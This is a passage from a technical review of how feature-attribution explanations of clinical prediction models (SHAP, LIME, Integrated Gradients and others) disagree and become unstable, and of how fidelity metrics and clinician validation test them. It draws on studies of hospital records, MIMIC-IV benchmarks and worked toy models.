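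Researchers do infer from near-zero attributions that an input has no effect, although the theorem undermines this inference. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a 2021 analysis of cancer trials by Ruishan Liu and colleagues, who took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the survival comparison. In general, a model can respond strongly to an input even when that input's attribution is zero.

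Changing an input and running the model again shows exactly how the output responds to that one new value. Testing a range of values takes more runs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to check whether changing ten features by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. The check would raise no false alarms and catch over 90% of real effects, provided the output never changes faster than the inputs. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. Before running any of these tests, the user has to decide which inputs change, how far, and what stays the same. A ranked list of factors is attractive partly because it seems to spare the user that work.

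### When two explanations disagree

Few users check an attribution against the model's behaviour. They are more likely to notice a problem when two explanations conflict. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always ran more than one explanation method on a prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. They counted results as disagreeing when the top features differed, came in a different order or had opposite signs. Nearly all thought that attribution values were not comparable across methods.

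The researchers turned these descriptions into measures. Feature agreement is the fraction of the top k features that two explanations share, and rank agreement counts only the shared features that are in the same position. Six popular explanation methods, tested on four datasets, often disagreed. The researchers also showed conflicting pairs of explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, the data scientists either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

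What a conflict means depends on what changed between the two explanations:

- If two methods explain the same model, the conflict comes from the methods.
- If one method gives different results when someone runs it twice on the same model, the conflict comes from random sampling inside the method.
- If one method explains two equally accurate models, the conflict may come from a real difference between the models.

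A conflict between methods counts against the explanations even if both programs work correctly. LIME's slopes and SHAP's shares may both be right, but at most one of them answers the doctor's question. If a display labels either list "the reasons for this score", the doctor cannot tell which quantity it shows.

Agreement between explanation methods is weaker evidence than it looks that they reflect the model's reasoning. SHAP and Integrated Gradients gave the same values for both of the two-sign models, so neither method could be used to distinguish them. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train models so that explanation methods agree, with developers controlling how much disagreement remains. This spares users from choosing between conflicting explanations, but it changes the model, and two methods with the same flaw can agree on a wrong explanation.

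Sampling noise is easy to measure by rerunning the method on the same model. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) did this with a neural network trained on a public dataset of breast tumours, which has 30 measurements per tumour and therefore 435 pairs of measurements. They ran a sampling version of SHAP 20 times, each with a new random set of 50 baseline cases. For 47 pairs, more than a tenth of the runs reversed the pair's usual order. With 200 baseline cases, the number of such pairs fell to 18. More computation therefore reduces this noise, and the exact version of SHAP for tree models has none.

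The team also retrained the network 20 times from different random starting points and explained each version. This time 380 pairs were unstable. Most of the variation therefore came from differences between the networks.

Explanations produced before and after retraining can differ and both be correct, because the retrained model may rely on different inputs. Suppose a ward model relies on the current oxygen saturation, and after retraining it is equally accurate but relies on the lowest saturation of the past 24 hours. A faithful explanation method must rank these two inputs differently before and after retraining.

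Retraining instability does count against the separate claim that the top-ranked input is important for the illness. In *Trade-offs in the design of explainable prediction models for health care*, Markus, Kors and colleagues report that models built from health records were unstable in the variables they included and in the signs of the coefficients, so the same variable could appear to raise risk in one model and lower it in another. They warn against using such models to identify "risk factors".

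### Why correlated inputs trade places

When two inputs to a boosted tree model carry nearly the same information, whichever one the first tree splits on removes most of the error that either could have removed, so later trees gain less from the other. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) presents evidence that this process concentrates SHAP credit on an arbitrary input in a correlated group.

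Caraker and colleagues derive that, in an idealised case, the first input gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many splits as the other, where ρ is the correlation between them. At a correlation of 0.9, this ratio is 5.3. In the models they trained, it was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth, so the formula predicts the size of the effect poorly. They expect the effect to be small in models that average separately trained trees, as the Brisbane team's preferred model did, but they did not test this.

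Their main theorem concerns rankings of inputs by importance across a whole model, usually measured by the average size of the SHAP values. It uses three properties:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one input above another whenever the first has the larger attribution in that model.
- It is stable if it stays the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- It is complete if it puts every pair of inputs in order, with no ties. (This has nothing to do with completeness in the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues.)

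No ranking of inputs can be faithful, stable and complete if two of the possible models rank some pair of inputs in opposite orders. Suppose one model relies more on the current saturation and the other relies more on the 24-hour minimum. A complete ranking has to rank one of these inputs above the other, and a stable ranking has to keep that order for both models, so it is unfaithful to one of the models.

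The proof is correct, and the team also verified it by computer. It is short because the conclusion follows almost directly from the premise that two models disagree, since no single list can then match both. Caraker and colleagues concede in an appendix that this version is "trivially impossible". The four-line proof does not use correlation. Correlation between two inputs makes the premise likely to hold, but only if the inputs are also about equally useful. In the tumour data, perimeter and area had a correlation of 0.98 and changed places 48% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but unequal importance, changed places 2% of the time. In a set of consumer loans, the borrower's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86 and never changed places.

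### How common is it?

Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets and found that retraining changed the ranking of inputs in 52 of them (68%). For each dataset, they identified pairs of inputs with a correlation above 0.5, trained 20 boosted-tree models with different random seeds, and ranked the inputs by average absolute SHAP value. They counted a dataset as unstable if any correlated pair appeared in its less common order in more than 10% of the models (at least 3 of the 20).

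A dataset with 100 inputs meets this criterion even if only the 70th and 71st most important ones change places. According to the paper's introduction, the "most important feature" changes in 68% of the datasets, but the survey did not measure how often the top feature changes.

The team calls 68% a lower bound because 20 models are too few to catch every unstable pair. They calculate that a pair whose true rate is exactly 10% has only a 32% chance of crossing the threshold. But chance also produces false positives. A pair with a true rate of 5% crosses the threshold 7.5% of the time, so a dataset with 30 such pairs that varied independently would count as unstable about 90% of the time. This may partly explain why 35% of datasets with fewer than 20 inputs counted as unstable, compared with 93% of the rest.

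The result also depends on how the models were trained. Each tree used a random 80% of the rows and a random 80% of the inputs. In a separate test without random sampling, the software produced the same ranking whatever the seed. But removing the sampling may not keep rankings stable for a hospital, which will eventually retrain on new patients. In the tumour data, changing only the training rows also made dozens of pairs unstable.

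The survey offers less evidence about medicine than it seems to. Caraker and colleagues report instability in six of nine "healthcare-related" datasets, but one of the nine is about software defects and another is about the biodegradability of chemicals. None is described as containing ward observations recorded over time.

Their evidence is also about rankings for whole models, whereas a doctor sees a ranking for one patient. They argue that single-patient rankings are, on average, at least as unstable. This assumes that two inputs are as close in importance for an individual as they are overall, but they may be far apart for a patient with one very abnormal reading.

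### Averaging over many models

Their proposed remedy, DASH, changes the explanation but not the hospital's model. Developers train about 25 versions of the model with different random seeds, calculate each input's average SHAP size in every version, and average the results across versions. For each pair of inputs, they divide the average difference in SHAP size by its standard error. If the result is below 1.96, they report the two as tied.

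In simulated data with a correlation of 0.9, averaging 25 models cut the rate of swaps from about 19% to 4%. In the tumour data, perimeter and area still swapped places 30% of the time with 25 models. The rate fell to zero with 50, but this means little because the team had trained only 50 models, so every average of 50 used the same ones. The team's formula gives about 120 as the number of models needed for that pair.

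Averaging takes extra computing and loses the order of inputs within a correlated group. Caraker and colleagues see losing the order as minor, since it would change with the next training run anyway. They are right when the goal is to study which measurements tend to predict deterioration, because reporting the inputs as tied is better than ranking them arbitrarily.

A doctor judging an alarm needs to know what the hospital's own model relied on. If that model uses the current saturation and ignores the 24-hour minimum, an average over 25 models may still credit the two equally. A doctor who suspects a loose oxygen probe would then underestimate how much the alarm depends on the probe's current reading. As with conditional SHAP, the explanation reflects the data more and the model less. Caraker and colleagues accept this limit and recommend that, for debugging a deployed model, its own SHAP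 values be shown with a warning about instability.

### Conflicting lists from two Australian hospitals

Several of these problems occur together in hospital records. In the 2023 conference paper *Elucidating Discrepancy in Explanations of Predictive Models Developed Using EMR* (electronic medical records), Brankovic, Huang and colleagues compared explanations for two tasks. These were predicting readmission within 30 days at Queensland Children's Hospital and predicting red flags within eight hours at the Princess Alexandra Hospital.

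For each task they built three models and obtained one list of inputs from each. They read the coefficients of a logistic regression that drops weak inputs, applied SHAP to boosted trees, and applied Deep Taylor Decomposition to a neural network. This method works backwards through the network's layers, dividing the output among the units that contributed to it until it reaches the inputs. The lists below show the top five inputs for the ward task, added up over all patients.

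| Rank | Boosted trees, SHAP | Logistic regression, coefficients | Neural network, Deep Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Length of stay | Length of stay | Level of consciousness |
| 2 | Oxygen saturation | Oxygen saturation | Oxygen flow rate |
| 3 | Systolic blood pressure | Count of systolic pressure readings | Number of measured events |
| 4 | Number of vital signs recorded | Count of breathing-rate readings | Number of vital signs recorded |
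| 5 | Lowest oxygen saturation | Diastolic blood pressure | Oxygen saturation |

Only oxygen saturation is on all three lists. The trees share two of their five factors with the regression and two with the neural network, and the regression and the network share one. On the readmission task, all three lists begin with the number of previous inpatient stays, but the SHAP and Deep Taylor lists have nothing else in common.

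This comparison can't show that the explanation methods are unreliable, because both the model and the method changed from one column to the next. The neural network may have relied more on the level of consciousness than the trees did, in which case the lists differ because they are faithful. Or the two methods may have produced different lists from similar behaviour. Running SHAP on all three models would isolate the differences between models, and running several methods on one model would isolate the differences between methods. A coefficient in the regression column is an effect per unit of the input, while a SHAP value also depends on how far the patient is from average, so the two could rank inputs differently even for the same regression.

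Brankovic and colleagues name dependence between inputs, particularly physiological signals, as one of the likely causes. Vital signs move together because the body's systems compensate for one another. When a patient's lungs begin to fail, oxygen saturation drops, breathing and heart rate rise, and staff turn up the oxygen and take readings more often. A model can detect the decline through any of these inputs, so models from different training runs, or of different types, may rely on different inputs with little loss of accuracy.

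The way developers prepare the data adds to the overlap. The ward records included systolic, diastolic and mean arterial pressure, and the mean can be estimated closely from the other two. Current saturation and its recent minimum overlap in a similar way. Rankings change when inputs are highly correlated and about equally useful, as these are.

Some of the conflict in the table may therefore be superficial. The trees list systolic pressure and the regression lists diastolic pressure, but both models use blood pressure. If each list gave one total for breathing and oxygen, one for circulation and one for the level of monitoring, the trees and the regression would look much more alike. The neural network would still differ, since its top five include no blood pressure. A grouped list would also change less from one training run to the next, although a doctor could not use it to decide which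 oxygen reading to check.

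## How do algorithmic tests measure faithfulness, and can the tests be trusted?

Comparing two explanations cannot show which one describes the model, so researchers also compare explanations with the model itself. They use fidelity metrics, which an algorithm computes without help from clinicians. Some metrics check whether the values in an explanation add up to the model's output. Others are perturbation tests, which alter or remove inputs and record how the output changes.

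### Reproducing the model's output

A feature attribution implies a risk estimate of its own. With SHAP, this is the baseline risk plus all the patient's SHAP values. With LIME, it is the value of the fitted line at the patient's record. Qureshi, Noor and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability in action*, measure how close this implied estimate, g(x), comes to the model's estimate, f(x), in two ways:

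- Output reconstruction is the average over patients of 1 − |f(x) − g(x)|. A value of 1 means that the two estimates always match.
- Surrogate agreement is the share of patients for whom f(x) and g(x) lead to the same yes-or-no prediction. A surrogate is a simple model, such as LIME's line, that stands in for the complex one.

The team explained a forest of 100 decision trees for each of four public health datasets, which had between 520 and 26,284 records. The tumour task involves diagnosis rather than forecasting, but the metrics work the same way.

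| Dataset | LIME, reconstruction | LIME, agreement | SHAP, reconstruction | SHAP, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesarean section | 0.890 | 0.932 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Diabetic eye disease | 0.832 | 0.538 | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| Breast tumours | 0.883 | 0.983 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Early diabetes | 0.791 | 0.917 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

For eye disease, LIME's linear model agreed with the random forest's yes-or-no prediction for only 54% of patients. For the other 46%, a doctor reading the coefficients would see an explanation of the opposite prediction.

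We learn much less from SHAP's perfect reconstruction score, because SHAP values add up to the prediction by construction. Qureshi and colleagues call the score an expected property of the method when it explains tree models. The score depends only on the total, not on how the total is divided among the inputs. In Model A, the invented model whose estimate is high only when both warning signs are present, the patient's estimate is 40 points above the baseline. Splits of 20 and 20, 40 and 0, or 1,000 and −960 between the two signs would all reconstruct that estimate exactly.

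Reconstruction scores can rank two explanations in the wrong order for a doctor who wants to know how much correcting one sign would change the model's estimate. In both Model A and Model B, LIME scores lower than SHAP but comes closer to the true effect. LIME's line puts the Model A patient at 42% instead of 45%, so it scores 0.97 against SHAP's 1. Correcting one sign would lower the estimate by 35 points, and LIME gives each sign 25 points while SHAP gives each 20. In Model B, either sign is enough for a high estimate, so correcting one would not change it. LIME scores 0.96 and gives each sign 13 points, while SHAP again scores 1 and gives each 20.

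Qureshi and colleagues also measured how much explanations changed after adding a little random noise to the inputs. Stability on this test does not establish faithfulness, because an explanation that never changed would get a perfect score even if it did not reflect the model's reasoning. On the breast tumours, the most stable explanations came from TabNet, a neural network that selects its own inputs for each patient, but it classified only 43% of the tumours correctly. The team acknowledges that the noise ignored physiological ranges, so the result does not show whether an explanation would remain stable given the ordinary variation between two blood pressure readings.

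### Removing inputs

A perturbation test needs a rule for replacing a removed input, such as using zero, the average patient's value or another patient's value. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) puts eight such metrics in a common form. The best-known ones are below, where R is the set of inputs that the explanation identifies as important.

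- Comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R). If the named inputs mattered, removing them should lower the estimate, so higher is better.
- Sufficiency = f(x) − f(x with only R). If the named inputs are enough to support the estimate, keeping only them should leave it almost unchanged, so lower is better.
- Infidelity = the average of (Σ φⱼIⱼ − [f(x) − f(x − I)])². Iⱼ is the amount by which the test lowers input j, and φⱼ is that input's attribution. The sum is the fall that the attributions predict, and the square bracket is the fall that actually happens. Lower is better.
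- Deletion area = the average of f as the test removes inputs one at a time, starting with the one ranked most important. A good ranking makes the estimate fall quickly, so lower is better.
- Insertion area = the average of f as the test starts from a record with every input replaced and restores them one at a time, most important first. Higher is better.

Suppose an explanation of the patient with both warning signs names only low blood pressure.

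| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from the full record | 45% | 45% |
| Estimate without the named sign | 10% | 45% |
| Estimate with only the named sign | 10% | 45% |
| Comprehensiveness | 35 points (good) | 0 points (bad) |
| Sufficiency | 35 points (bad) | 0 points (good) |

In each model, the two metrics give opposite results for the same explanation, and all four results are correct. In Model A, the estimate is high only when low blood pressure and the other sign are both present. In Model B, low blood pressure is enough by itself to make the estimate high, but the estimate would stay high without it.

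Which explanation gets the lower (better) infidelity score depends on which inputs the test's designer chooses to change together. If the test removes one sign at a time, SHAP's "+20, +20" has an infidelity of (20 − 35)² = 225 in Model A, while an explanation that gives each sign 35 points has an infidelity of 0. If the test removes both signs at once, SHAP's infidelity is 0 and the other explanation's is (70 − 40)² = 900.

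In the deletion test, Model A's estimate is 10% after one sign is removed and 5% after both are, an average of 7.5%. Model B's estimates are 45% and 5%, an average of 25%. The signs are interchangeable, so every ranking of them gets the same score within each model, and Model A's better score has nothing to do with the quality of its explanation. Raw scores are only comparable between explanations of the same model's predictions for the same patients.

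Both areas also rely on the assumption that the top inputs in one ranking can be the right set at every size. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) shows that if the best set of inputs at each size contains the best set one size smaller, the ranking with the best insertion area gives the best set at every size. Interactions between inputs can break this condition. For example, lactate might raise the risk estimate more than any other single input, while low blood pressure and fast breathing together raise it more than any pair that includes lactate. A ranking that starts with lactate then cannot have the best pair as its first two inputs.

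### Retraining, scrambling and known rules

A model trained only on complete records may respond erratically when inputs are removed, so a fall in its estimate could come from the unfamiliar form of the record rather than the lost information. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) credits this objection to Hooker and colleagues, who proposed retraining the model after removal. Their test removes the inputs the explanation ranks highest from every record, trains a new model on what is left and measures how much less accurate it is than the original. A large fall in accuracy counts in the explanation's favour.

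Retraining the model on the altered records means it is no longer tested on data unlike its training data, but the test now concerns a different model. Suppose a ward model relies on the current oxygen saturation, and a faithful explanation ranks it first. When the developers remove that input and retrain, the new model can use the lowest saturation of the past 24 hours instead, so accuracy barely falls and the faithful explanation gets a poor score. The test measures how much information the removed inputs add to the remaining ones, which is a property of the data.

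Randomisation checks are simpler. The tester scrambles the model's learned weights, or trains it on shuffled outcomes, and then explains it again. One way to score the result is to calculate the rank correlation between the old and new attributions, which should be close to zero because nothing the model had learned remains. According to Picard and colleagues, the original checks on image models exposed methods whose output depended only on the picture. Failing is therefore strong evidence against a method, but passing is only weak evidence for it. For example, SHAP values would change if someone scrambled Model A, yet they are identical for Models A and B.

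Researchers can also simulate data with a known rule and measure recovery, the share of an explanation's top k inputs that the rule uses (|top k ∩ true inputs| / k). But the model may not have learned the rule. In Chen and colleagues' gene simulation, conditional SHAP described the model less accurately than interventional SHAP but had higher recovery, partly because it credited genes in the rule that the model had dropped. Testers can avoid this problem by writing the model by hand, as with Models A and B, but such models are much simpler than the ones hospitals want explained.

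### A benchmark on hospital records

Fan and colleagues ran comprehensiveness and sufficiency tests on MIMIC-IV, a public database of hospital records, using the open-source software library PyHealth. They trained nine neural networks, three for each of three tasks: predicting death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). The three networks for each task were StageNet (which reads a patient's events in order), a version of StageNet with an added attention layer, and a transformer.

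The team used six methods to explain predictions for about 1,000 randomly chosen records per task, and added a baseline that highlighted inputs at random. One of the six, DeepLIFT, compares each unit's activity for the patient with its activity for a reference record and passes the differences back through the network, layer by layer. Another, GIM, adjusts gradients to account for how attention layers compensate when an input changes. For each pair, the team compared methods by comprehensiveness × (1 − sufficiency).

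| Method | Pairs in which it beat random | Pairs in which it beat Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Chefer | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 9 of 9 | not applicable |
| SHAP | 9 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| GIM | 7 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| DeepLIFT | 6 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| LIME | 6 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

(Chefer needs attention layers, so it ran on only six pairs.)

LIME and DeepLIFT each did worse than random highlighting in three of nine pairs, which is a serious failure. All three of DeepLIFT's failures involved networks with attention layers. SHAP never did worse than random highlighting, but Fan and colleagues advise against both SHAP and LIME for networks of this kind, partly because they are slow.

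LIME may have done poorly partly because it had only 200 artificial variants of each record, whereas Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 to explain a single prediction. More variants would probably help, but they would make LIME even slower. The benchmark also includes some poor models, such as a transformer that no hospital would deploy. It predicted the right length-of-stay category for 24% of patients, against 59% for StageNet. A table of wins also doesn't show how large each win was.

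Multiplying the two metrics together also loses information. The one-sign explanation scores 0.35 × 0.65, or about 0.23, in Model A. In Model B it scores 0 × 1 = 0, the lowest possible score, even though that sign alone fully accounts for the estimate. A network that detects deterioration through any of several vital signs behaves like Model B, so a short, accurate explanation of it could also score zero.

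The way the test removed inputs may also have favoured some methods. If the test replaced them with values from the baseline record that Integrated Gradients uses, that method had an advantage because it shared a reference point with the test. The article does not state what replaced the removed inputs, so readers cannot tell whether this contributed to the strong result for Integrated Gradients.

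### One set of models, three ways to remove an event

Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, show how much the removal rule can matter. Their new explanation method is based on a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes the clinical model's internal activity using a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Each of the 1,280 entries covers a few clinical variables over specific periods. For instance, one entry became active when a patient's total carbon dioxide and base excess stayed low, a pattern of severe acidosis. Another small network then selects the entries that drive each patient's prediction. Unlike SHAP, the method uses the model's internal computation as well as its inputs and outputs.

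The team tested it on five network designs, using 74,766 intensive care records from MIMIC-IV and its predecessor, MIMIC-III, each covering 48 hours. The networks predicted death in hospital, readmission within 30 days and a stay of more than seven days. The team measured comprehensiveness for the top-ranked events, averaged it over several fractions of the record and repeated the test with three removal rules. Each cell below gives the best method and its score.

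| Network | Delete the event | Replace it with the variable's median | Replace it with the patient's nearest other reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete transformer | Autoencoder, 0.197 | Integrated Gradients, 0.100 | Autoencoder, 0.086 |
| Same, pretrained | Autoencoder, 0.071 | Integrated Gradients, 0.086 | Autoencoder, 0.076 |
| HyMaTE | Attention, 0.143 | Autoencoder, 0.099 | Autoencoder, 0.097 |
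| BAT | TSR, 0.100 | TSR, 0.071 | Autoencoder, 0.043 |
| STraTS | Dynamask, 0.252 | Integrated Gradients, 0.106 | TSR, 0.071 |

The autoencoder scores best on four, two or one of the networks, depending on which column of results is used. With medians, it scores best on only one network, by 0.099 to 0.098, which is well within the margin of error. The paper's abstract and conclusion are based on the nearest-reading column, which the team chose because it comes closest to a realistic alternative for the patient.

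Gradient-based methods (Integrated Gradients and TSR, which rescales gradients in two steps) have the best score on four of the five networks when medians replace the removed values. This would be expected if the methods benefit from using the same reference point as the test. Yeo and colleagues tried both zero and median references for these methods and kept the median because it gave better faithfulness scores. The scores of Dynamask, which learns a mask over each patient's record, vary even more with how the test handles removed values. On STraTS, it scores 0.034 when the nearest readings replace them and 0.252 when they are deleted.

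The three columns also measure different things. Deleting a lactate result removes both its value and the record that somebody ordered the test, which is itself a sign that staff were worried. Replacing the result with a median keeps that record and removes only the abnormal value. Replacing it with the patient's nearest other reading removes only what was particular to that moment. This last method is the most realistic of the three, but it can miss an influence that lasts for hours. If a patient's blood pressure has been low all day, the substitute is another low reading, and the estimate may hardly move even though the network relies heavily on low blood pressure.

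Another difficulty is that the autoencoder's selector was trained on two goals that resemble the tests. One goal, much like sufficiency, pushed the prediction from the selected entries towards the network's own prediction. The other, much like comprehensiveness, pushed the prediction from the remaining entries away from the network's prediction. This did not guarantee a good score, because the goals apply to dictionary entries, whereas the tests remove events from the record. A selector trained with the same goals on the network's raw internal activity scored only 0.038, which suggests that the dictionary contributes something.

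Møller and colleagues train an explanation network for image models directly on the area under the insertion curve. This is reasonable if one accepts that metric as the definition of faithfulness, but a high insertion score then mainly shows that the training worked. Evidence of faithfulness has to come from tests that the network was not trained on. They report that the network also does well on several such tests, including a randomisation check.

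### Impossible patients and the choice of baseline

The removal rule affects simple models as well as complicated networks. For example, if an interpretable score adds 0.1 points per year of age and 1 point per unit of lactate, a patient aged 80 with a lactate of 4 gets 8 points from age and 4 from lactate.

- Replacing each input with zero lowers the score by 8 points for age and 4 for lactate, so a good explanation must rank age first.
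- Replacing each with a typical value, say 65 years and a lactate of 1.5, lowers it by 1.5 points for age and 2.5 for lactate, so lactate must come first.
- Adding random noise between 0 and 1 changes the score by 0.05 points on average for age and 0.5 for lactate. Here the patient's own values make no difference, and the order depends only on the weights.

Picard and colleagues prove that, for linear models, the test's baseline determines which explanation methods score best. When zero replaces the removed inputs, the methods with the best deletion score include Integrated Gradients and others that multiply an input's weight by its value. When the test adds uniform noise, the best methods use the gradient alone. All these methods describe the linear model correctly in their own terms.

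They then compared more than 15 attribution methods on an image-recognition network, using baselines such as black, blurred and shuffled pixels. The ranking by deletion score changed greatly with the baseline. The ranking by insertion score was much steadier, but that was because about 80% of the score came from images very unlike anything in the network's training data. An insertion test begins with every pixel missing, so the score mostly reflects how quickly the restored pixels produce an image the network recognises.

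In medical data, the equivalent problem is a record of an impossible patient. A deletion test may set the number of vital signs recorded to zero while leaving a full set of readings in place. An insertion test may give an otherwise average patient an oxygen saturation of 80%, with calm breathing and no supplemental oxygen. The model's estimate for such a record may be arbitrary, but the metric still counts it. SHAP has the same weakness when it combines values from different patients, so a test that also combines them may miss the resulting errors.

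Picard and colleagues looked for a baseline that removes the information from part of an image while keeping the image realistic. None of the existing baselines did both well, because those that removed more information made the image less realistic. For most baselines, the network assigned a confident label to an image made of nothing but the baseline, so "removed" pixels still supplied evidence for some label. Patient records have the same problem, since a record made entirely of medians still describes a patient with some level of risk.

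They propose computing an image that leaves the network's last hidden layer inactive and taking the replacement pixels from it. This improved the trade-off for images. A hospital using this method would need to compute a separate baseline for every model and still check that the resulting records were medically possible.

### When metrics reverse each other's verdicts

Even with the baseline fixed, metrics can contradict one another. Shanklin and colleagues built a small model with four inputs, each present or absent. Its score is 20 when all four are present, and adding an input never lowers it. Removing one of the four lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the input. They then scored three explanations of the same output, using each explanation's two highest-ranked inputs to compute sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

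| Attributions to inputs 1–4 | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation ranks first on one metric. The explanation in the top row gives the exact effect of removing each input alone, so its infidelity is zero, but it ranks last on the other two metrics because the inputs interact. Inputs 1 and 2 have the largest separate effects, but keeping only those two lowers the score to 1. A developer could therefore present any of the three explanations as the most faithful by choosing the metric.

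Shanklin and colleagues argue that such reversals arise because attributions can be interpreted in different ways, not because researchers disagree about what faithfulness is or because some metrics are bad. They accept that an explanation is faithful if it accurately describes the model's behaviour, but a list of attributions does not specify which claim it makes about that behaviour. One reader may take it as a prediction of how the output changes when a single input changes, and another as a set of inputs that is enough to produce the output. Each metric tests one of these claims. It is therefore a mistake to look for a single correct metric, and whoever chooses a metric has to justify it by how people will use the explanation.

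Their worked example is the notice that an American lender must send when it refuses someone credit, giving the principal reasons. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons with the largest SHAP values. Suppose that, as in Model A, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points to an applicant's default risk score only when both are present. SHAP assigns 2 points to each. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, so a notice limited to two reasons lists only those. If the figure for credit use is a clerical error, correcting it would remove 4 points, but the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

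Ranking reasons by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this case but fail when a model adds a penalty if either of two factors is bad, as in Model B. When both are bad, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking gives neither factor any weight. Shanklin and colleagues therefore do not replace one rule with another. They do find support for using someone close to the standard for approval as the baseline, rather than an ideal customer, because a notice has to explain why the lender refused the application.

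On a ward, the same approach shows which test to use. A doctor who suspects a loose oxygen probe needs to know how the model's output would change if that one reading were different, so the appropriate test is infidelity with one input changed at a time. A developer deciding whether the model can do without an input should remove it and retrain the model. Someone who wants to know whether the three listed factors account for the alarm needs a sufficiency test. By analogy with the credit notice, a reasonable baseline for explaining an alarm would be a similar patient just below the alarm threshold.

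This reply deals well with disagreement among metrics. It helps less with impossible patients, because the tester still has to run the model on altered records after settling the claim. Narrow questions reduce that problem too. Changing an oxygen reading from 82% to 96% usually produces a record that the ward might see, whereas removing half of a patient's inputs almost never does. If a hospital shows staff one ranked list and lets them use it for every question, there is no single claim to test, and a good score on one metric does not validate the list for its other uses.

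### Gaps between groups of patients

A fidelity score is usually an average over patients. If an explanation method scores 0.95 for nine patients in ten and 0.60 for the rest, the average is still high, at 0.915, and a doctor treating someone in the smaller group couldn't tell from the average alone that the method scores lower for that group. The fidelity gap is the difference between two groups' average scores, here 0.35.

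Gaps between patient groups are likely. A single baseline suits typical patients best. Someone on long-term dialysis has a creatinine level many times the population median, so a test that substitutes the median produces an implausible record of a dialysis patient with apparently healthy kidneys. Methods that learn from past records, such as the autoencoder, have fewer examples to learn from for small groups. LIME's linear approximation fits poorly wherever the model relies on interactions between features, which may happen more for some groups than for others.

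The published benchmarks offer little evidence on the size of these gaps. Qureshi and colleagues report fidelity for each dataset as a whole, and Fan and colleagues count wins for each pair of model and task. Scores vary enough between patients that sizable gaps are possible, but this variation also makes gaps hard to detect. In the Caesarean data, LIME's reconstruction score averaged 0.890 with a standard deviation of 0.152. The average for a group of 25 patients would have a standard error of about 0.03, so a true gap of 0.05 could easily be mistaken for chance variation.

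The measured gap between patient groups also depends on the metric. Output reconstruction would show no gap for SHAP on tree models, since the values add up to the prediction for every patient. Comprehensiveness could show a gap unrelated to the explanations. If the model gives younger patients an average risk of 5%, removing inputs can lower their estimates by at most 5 points on average, whereas estimates for older patients with an average risk of 40% can fall by up to 40 points. A fairer comparison would subtract from each group's score the score obtained by removing randomly chosen inputs for the same patients.

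## What does validation by clinicians show?

Fidelity metrics compare an explanation with the model it describes. Clinicians can't make that comparison, because they see the estimate and the list of factors but not the computation between them. They have to compare the explanation with something they do know. Clinician validation takes four main forms:

- Checks against medical knowledge. Someone, often the developers themselves, asks whether the top factors are known risk factors for the outcome. This measures how well the explanation fits the textbook.
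- Expert ratings. Clinicians look at explanations and score them, usually on a scale from disagree to agree. This measures how sensible and clear they find them.
- Agreement with experts' own judgements. Clinicians rank the inputs or judge claims about them, and researchers calculate how closely the explanation matches. This measures its similarity to the experts' beliefs.
- Comparison with a recorded cause. Researchers check whether the top factor matches an event in the hospital's records, such as the vital sign that later set off an alarm. This measures how well the explanation anticipates the event.

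Textbook checks, ratings and rankings all measure whether an explanation is plausible. Comparing an explanation with a recorded cause doesn't depend on anyone's opinion and comes closer to testing whether the explanation is useful, but none of the four methods tests whether it is faithful to the model's reasoning.

### Known risk factors and expert ratings

Checking the top factors against medical knowledge takes little effort, and explanations often pass. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit*, a 2026 review of models for patients with sepsis, counts 64 studies that reported some form of explanation. The leading factors were often clinically plausible, such as age, lactate and signs of organ failure. But *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* cites a comparison by Stenwig and colleagues of several models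 that predict death in intensive care. The models' SHAP rankings differed considerably from each other and "did in multiple cases not correspond to common medical theory".

A match between a model's explanation and clinicians' knowledge can be weak evidence when the model detects disease that is already present. In *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, Suleiman, Garba and colleagues (2026) reviewed 169 studies and found that 122 detected existing disease instead of forecasting it. Explanations of such models often rank creatinine and estimated filtration rate near the top. Doctors use those same measurements to diagnose the disease, so the match shows little more than that the model has learned the diagnostic criteria.

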